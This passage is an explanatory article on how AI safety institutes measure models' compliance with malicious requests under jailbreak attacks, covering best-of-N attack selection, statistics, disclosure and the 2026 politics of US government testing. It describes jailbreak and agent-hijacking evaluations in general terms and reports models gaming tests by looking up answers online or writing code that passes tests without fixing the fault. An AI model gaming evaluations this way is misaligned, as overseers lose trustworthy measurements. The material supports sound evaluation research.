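| Persuasion | 22% | 36% | 100% |
| Most successful of eight attacks on each model | 30% | 50% | 100% |

A tester who used only the science-fiction scenario would rank Qwen3 as the most vulnerable model and see little difference between the other two. One who used only persuasion would find that Vicuna answered every request. The persuasion attack had five tries per request and the scenario had one, so the table doesn't show which attack is stronger. Within each row, though, all three models received the same treatment.

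The argument for the best attack is that real attackers use whatever works. A developer also gains little by training its model against one famous jailbreak if the tester can switch to another. But the result depends on which attacks are on the list. If most of the 30 jailbreaks had been written to break American chatbots, they would probably work best on those models and make Chinese models look safer than they are. When attacks are tailored to each model, a tester who spends a week on one model and a day on another is partly measuring their own effort. NIST's tailored hijacking attacks raised the success rate from 11 to 81 percent, which shows how much that effort can matter. UK AISI takes a third approach and measures the effort itself.

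Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that even the best attack's rate leaves out too much. Many attacks have adjustable settings, so they want testers to publish the best rate, the average rate over all the settings tried, and the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting. They also propose a measure of how untypical the best result is:

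(best rate − average rate) ÷ best rate

Researchers tested 36 variants of an attack that disguises requests in a code. On the small model Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81 percent of requests and the average variant on 16 percent, but every request succeeded under at least one variant. On Llama 3.1, the best variant succeeded on 17 percent and the average variant on 3 percent, and 43 percent of requests succeeded under at least one. Mistral-7B was more vulnerable on all three measures, but its rate was nearly five times that of Llama 3.1 for the best variant and little more than twice as high when success under any variant counted.

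Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate shows what the strongest single variant can do, but object that an attacker who switches between variants can do more. Their average across variants is less useful, because it depends on how many poor variants the tester includes. Fifteen of the 36 variants never worked on Mistral-7B, and leaving them out would raise the average from 16 to 27 percent without changing the model or the attack.

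For someone choosing between models, it is probably fairer to test each model with whichever attack from a shared list works best against it, provided that the tester gives every model the same number of attempts and chooses the attack using different requests from those used for scoring. Using the same attack on every model is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a particular weakness has gone. Testers who have already run all 30 jailbreaks on every model can report both results with almost no extra work.

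### Ratios near zero

When one model complies with very few requests, a change of one or two can greatly alter the ratio between two models' compliance rates but hardly changes the gap between them. Suppose one model complies with 28 of 30 requests and another with 2. The first complies 14 times as often, and the gap is 87 percentage points. If the second had complied with one request, the ratio would be 28 and the gap 90 points. If it had complied with three, the ratio would be about 9 and the gap 83 points. If it had refused everything, the ratio would be undefined and the gap 93 points.

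The interval for 2 of 30 has the same effect. Even if the first model's rate were exactly 93 percent, the second's true rate could be between 2 and 21 percent, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to about 50. The difference would be between 72 and 91 points, so the first model is clearly more compliant, but "14 times" is far more precise than the evidence allows. If the American models' rate for agent hijacking was similarly low, a few more successful attacks on them could have halved CAISI's figure of "12 times more likely".

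The ratio between two rates also depends on which outcome the writer counts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 percent of malicious requests and the US models answered 8 percent, a ratio of about 12 to 1. If the writer counts unanswered requests instead, the US models' rate is 92 percent and R1-0528's is 6 percent, so the US models' rate is about 15 times as high.

### Averages over reference models

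The 8 percent for the US reference models is an average, so it depends on which models the tester includes. If it gives equal weight to all four American models that CAISI tested in 2025, three-quarters of that weight is on OpenAI's models. Three of the four American models in the 2026 safeguards tests were Anthropic's. A change in the "US" average between the two years could therefore reflect the switch from mostly OpenAI models to mostly Anthropic models.

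Averages make ratios even more ambiguous. Suppose the four US models had rates of 2, 3, 5 and 22 percent, which average 8 percent. R1-0528's 94 percent is about 12 times that average. But it is 47 times the lowest rate and about 4 times the highest, and its ratios to the four rates average about 25. A writer could accurately call either 12 or 25 an average ratio.

The average fairly describes how the group behaved as a whole, but a buyer choosing between two products needs each one's rate.

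### Four comparisons

Comparisons are most reliable when two models take the same test, because the tester can hold the requests, the attack and the grader constant. The tester can also compare the models request by request. For this, *PACE* specifies the exact McNemar test, which considers only the cases where two systems had different results. Suppose model A complies with 2 of 30 requests and model B with 8. If B's eight include both of A's, the models differ on six requests, all in A's favour, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3 percent of the time. If the two sets don't overlap, the models differ on ten requests, eight in A's favour and two in B's, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time. The evidence that A is safer is therefore stronger in the first case, even though the totals are the same.

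Models that take the same test may still be tested in different forms. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers 56 models. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so its results, like CAISI's, don't show how well the developers trained their models. The index score also rises when a model answers harmless requests, so two models' scores can differ even if their malicious-request rates are the same.

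Testing one model twice mainly gives information about the tests. If only the attack changes, the difference between the two rates shows the effect of the attack on that model. A difference between subjects is harder to interpret because one set of requests may be more provocative than the other. GLM-5.2 answered biology questions more readily than cyber requests, for example, but the two sets may not have been equally provocative. The Microsoft researchers liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They would accept a comparison between subjects if the requests in each came from real use, because the rates would then show how often the model complies with what people ask.

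Comparing one model over time requires an unchanged test, but such a test becomes less informative as developers learn to pass it. If the tester keeps adding new jailbreaks to the list behind a best-of-30 rate, the rate for an unchanged model can rise but not fall. The tester can avoid both problems by writing new requests and running both the old and new versions of the model on them. This is easy with open-weight models, because old copies remain available. With a closed model, it depends on the company, which may have withdrawn the old version or changed the filters around it. If the old version is gone, a fall from 20 to 10 percent between two different tests could mean that the model improved or that the second test was easier.

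Two models in different tests usually can't be ranked, because any difference in their rates may come from the tests. The mix of requests alone can reverse the order. *PACE* doesn't pool attack success rates from different benchmarks, on the grounds that their definitions of success aren't comparable. A ranking may still be possible when the known differences between the tests all favour one model and it does worse anyway. GLM-5.2 probably faced a stronger attack than R1-0528 and still complied less often, so the attack can't easily explain the difference. The requests could explain it if the 2026 set was more blatantly malicious than the 2025 set.

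A model tested in both years would help separate the two explanations. If it complied with 90 percent of the 2025 requests and 85 percent of the 2026 ones, the new test would seem only slightly easier to pass, although the change might affect other models differently. The US centre could separate the explanations more directly by running R1-0528, whose weights anyone can still download, on the 2026 requests with the same 30 jailbreaks and grader.

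## What an evaluator has to publish for a rate to be checked

Readers can tell whether two rates are comparable only if the evaluators explain how they produced them. To make a malicious-request rate checkable, an evaluator needs to publish:

- where the requests came from, how many there were and some examples, so that readers can spot requests that repeat each other or aren't really malicious
- the class of attack and the rule for choosing it, which show whether luck or extra effort raised one model's rate
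- the exact model version, where it ran and which safeguards were on, so that nobody credits the model with a filter's refusals
- the grader, its instructions and how often it agreed with people, which show how far false alarms and missed answers could have moved the rate
- the number of attempts per request and the rule for combining them, since repetition alone can raise a rate
- the number of compliant responses and the number graded, which reveal a small sample
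- an interval, and whether it covers only these requests or similar ones too, so that readers don't mistake chance for a difference between models
- any requests or runs left out, and why, because the evaluator may have dropped inconvenient ones
- who asked for the test, who paid for it and what ties the evaluator has to developers, which help readers look for bias in the choices above

Much of this also appears in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute. The institute wants evaluators to disclose as much as they safely can, and to give the version and prompt of any AI model that does the grading.

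Most of these items take only a line or two. The counts are especially useful because readers can test other claims against them. For example, NIST's announcement doesn't give the count behind DeepSeek's 94 percent in 2025. If CAISI gave each request one yes-or-no verdict, that rate can't have come from a set of 30, the size of the 2026 cyber set, because 28 out of 30 rounds to 93 percent and 29 out of 30 rounds to 97.

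Excluding requests can change a rate, and readers can't tell from the rate alone that any were excluded. Suppose a closed model complies with 3 of 30 requests, refuses 17, and returns an error for the other 10. An evaluator who drops the errors as failed runs reports 3 of 20, or 15 percent. If the errors came from a filter that blocked the requests, they were refusals, and the rate is 3 of 30, or 10 percent.

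Even a few sample requests help readers check a rate if the evaluator draws them at random. Suppose 10 of 30 requests are not clearly malicious. Five requests drawn at random would include at least one of those 10 about 89 percent of the time, while five that the evaluator picked as good examples might include none.

### What four evaluations disclosed

The table compares what each body published with its main result. The DeepSeek column covers NIST's announcement, not the longer technical report.

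| Item | CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | CAISI on GLM-5.2, 2026 (cyber requests) | UK AISI on two systems, 2025 | GAO on four chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and number of requests | Not given | 30, written by CAISI | Subject only: biological misuse | Two scenarios |
| Sample requests | None | None | None | None |
| Attack and how chosen | "Common" technique, no reason given | Best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model | Experts searched until one worked | "Common" techniques |
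| Model and safeguards | R1-0528 named, safeguards not given | Both given in detail | Names withheld | Platforms named, but not matched to plans |
| Grader and agreement with people | Not given | Unnamed AI models, no agreement figure | Not given | Outside experts |
| Attempts | Not given | Not given | One search per system | One investigation per platform |
| Counts | Percentages only | Bars in a chart | 10 minutes and over 7 hours | 4 of 4 |
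| Interval | None | None described | None | None |
| Exclusions | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Who asked | Linked to the AI Action Plan | Not given | The institute's own work with developers | Senator Hassan |

A reader needs both the rate and the method to check a result. CAISI published only the rate for DeepSeek and only the method for GLM-5.2. GAO's count is complete, which was easy because there were only four investigations.

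The blank in the last row for GLM-5.2 matters because CAISI tests Chinese models while working closely with their American competitors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. Such ties don't make a rate wrong, but they give readers a reason to ask, for instance, whether the list of jailbreaks suited one country's models better than the other's.

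### NIST's draft and the network's practices

The US government has published voluntary draft guidance on how to run and report tests like these. NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released on 30 January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software does the scoring. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is mainly for technical staff, though CAISI also asked people who buy AI or read evaluation reports to comment on it.

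Two weeks later the institutes' international network published a list of practices its members agree on. CAISI had hosted the discussions in San Diego in December, and noted that the consensus reflected much of its own work, including the draft. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty and check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts. They should also consider different languages and cultures, and explain their headline findings in terms non-specialists can follow.

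Making a rate easy to follow can conflict with giving the details needed to check it. The phrase "94 percent of malicious requests" is easy to follow, but it omits the model, the jailbreak and the number of requests. A headline such as "28 of 30 requests, using a public jailbreak" would be hardly any longer.

The members left open how much information evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be. In July the network went into more detail in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws heavily on NIST's draft. Although refusal tests are outside its scope, much of its advice suits them. It recommends that evaluators:

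- record whether safeguards were on, which jailbreaks they tried and what effect these had
- compare an AI grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample
- run several trials of each item and report the uncertainty
- keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader, with the software version and settings

For the last of these, evaluators only need to keep the logs, not publish them. An auditor can't check a grader's work years later if nobody saved the responses.

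NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators always grade models in the same way, but allows them to attack each model with different prompts if they want to know what it can be made to do. An evaluator could therefore choose the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model, but should use the same grader for all of them.

### How CAISI's reports measure up

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment describes its safeguard tests as "automated benchmark evaluations", the type that CAISI's own draft covers. The assessment closely follows NAAIMES's advice on describing the model, explaining which version CAISI ran, on what hardware, with what settings and safeguards, and why. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark scores, a check that NAAIMES recommends.

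CAISI did much less to support the malicious-request result. It doesn't report how well its AI graders agreed with people or how many times it sent each request. It also mentions no error bars for this test, although it explains them for the hijacking and capability tests.

CAISI doesn't mention using a separate set of requests to choose the jailbreak. NAAIMES calls failing to separate this data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in finding out what a model can do. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of items to adjust the test and the rest for the reported result. Of CAISI's 30 requests, that would leave six to nine for the reported rate, which is too few for it to be useful.

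CAISI also set a good example in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by stating that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results (CAISI, 2026). This mattered because the choice of benchmarks affected the finding. V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. Without the commitment, a critic could have accused CAISI of picking the tests on which V4 did badly.

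The same evaluation shows how to report exclusions. CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of a cost comparison and gave a reason for each. It also marked a score that it had estimated from only some of the tasks.

Malicious-request tests need precommitment because evaluators could otherwise choose which results to publish after seeing them. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on five subjects, with 30 requests each, and the model's true rate is 10 percent on all of them. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one subject will show a rate of 20 percent or more. An evaluator who published only that subject would report at least double the true rate without changing any verdicts. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to fix the subjects, requests, jailbreaks, grader, number of attempts and definition of compliance before testing. A dated public plan would be better than a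 statement in the final report, because readers could check it themselves.

CAISI has also published a review of cheating in its own capability tests. It searched the transcripts with an AI tool, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved Cybench hacking exercises three times by finding the answers online. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have fixed the real fault. CAISI warned that the tool could have missed other cases.

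Publishing this took some candour, because GPT-5's Cybench score had been used to argue that American models were ahead of DeepSeek's. The finding didn't overturn that argument, because Cybench has 40 tasks. Even if the three answers came from the same runs as the published score, they could have raised it by at most 7.5 points, and GPT-5 led DeepSeek's V3.1 by more than 30 points.

A similar review of responses to malicious requests could find answers that only repeat the question, or refusals that the grader mistook for help. The GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't include such a review.

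### The developers' complaint

Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have let UK AISI test their models but object that it and its US counterpart do not use standardised methods. The same model can get a good result from one institute and a bad one from the other, and the company may have to explain the difference to customers.

Developers could train their models to pass a standard test, and the Canadian institute warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage this. Standard reporting carries much less of that risk. If both institutes published the same kinds of facts about each test, customers could see why the results differed, and the institutes could still use new requests and attacks. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly proposes that AI audits in general include a standard summary of the context readers need. The Canadian institute cites CAISI's report template as an example,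 but wants such templates to stay flexible.

### The case for secrecy

Some of what an evaluator knows could help criminals, such as a working jailbreak or a detailed question about a weapon, particularly with a model answer attached. The Canadian institute compares publishing jailbreak tests in full to giving the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

Publishing the requests can also spoil the test, because developers can train on them. Releasing only some of the requests reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a developer can use those to generate many similar ones for training. The Canadian institute therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion, but it doesn't say how large.

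Developers have secrets to protect too. American companies voluntarily let CAISI test their models without filters, and they might stop if evaluators revealed how those filters worked.

These are good reasons for withholding the wording of jailbreaks, most of the requests and the design of filters, but not the number of requests, the number of compliant answers, the grader's error rates or the interval. The concern for developers' secrets hardly applies to GLM-5.2, since anyone can download it. Publishing an exact rate would give criminals little extra help in choosing a model, because they can try a few themselves and CAISI already names the models it considers weak.

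### Between secrecy and full publication

The Canadian institute suggests giving the public a general description, trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes more sensitive material, and the developer the details of its own model's weaknesses. Thurnherr (2025) likewise argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

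An evaluator could publish a random sample of its less dangerous requests, or all the requests from a test it no longer uses. If it publishes part of a current set, it can use the rest as a control. A later model that complies with 2 percent of the published requests and 20 percent of the withheld ones has probably learned to refuse the published ones specifically.

A sealed test set stays private. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Sealing the set stops developers from training on it but doesn't reassure readers who distrust the evaluator. For them, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the requests before testing. This short code is computed from the file and would change if anyone altered one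 letter, but it doesn't reveal the contents. An auditor who later saw the file could use the code to confirm that the evaluator hadn't swapped any requests after seeing the results.

An outside auditor with the right clearance could also judge whether the requests were malicious and regrade the answers. This would take little work because there are only 30 cyber requests.

A second institute could repeat the test. If it used the same requests and grader, it would catch mistakes in the set-up or arithmetic, but any bias in the requests would remain. Using its own requests and grader would show whether the finding holds more generally, though a different result would be harder to explain. Open-weight models suit this kind of check because both institutes can run identical copies. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI was a single shared evaluation, so it doesn't provide independent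 confirmation.

Software can sometimes let outsiders check data without seeing it. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that works on this kind of access. In a malicious-request test, a researcher might send CAISI a new grading program, and CAISI would run it on the private responses and return only the totals. The researcher could then see how much the rate depends on the grader. But totals can reveal individual results. Someone who asks for the number of compliant answers to all 30 requests, and then to 29 of them, can work out the verdict on the one left out, so CAISI would have to limit such questions. The researcher also couldn't judge whether the requests were fair without reading them.

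### The changes of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI directing the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. These details come from the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

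A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. In the 30 June letter, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible".

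CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported pause. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed. Yet the Associated Press (AP) reported on 8 November that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had "stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That can't be literally true of the whole period since June. The AP also reported that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing reports on "certain AI systems", which suggests a narrower restriction.

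All three assessments that came out after June concern Chinese models. The pause therefore probably either ended within weeks or never covered Chinese models, and mainly affected reviews of American ones. This is an inference, because the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Even before June, American models had appeared in CAISI's public reports mostly as comparisons for Chinese ones, so outsiders would find it hard to notice a restriction on reviews of American models.

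The order, as Budd describes it, concerns what models can do in cyberattacks, not how often they refuse malicious requests. The government could keep the capability results classified and still publish malicious-request rates. If it publishes the rates only for Chinese models, each may be accurate, but readers won't learn about any American model that did badly in an unpublished test.

The rules for testing have also been hard to see. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The administration later declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration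 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The centre may also have become less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Publishing the counts and the grader's error rates would cost little of that, and would let readers check a finding even if they didn't trust the office that approved it.
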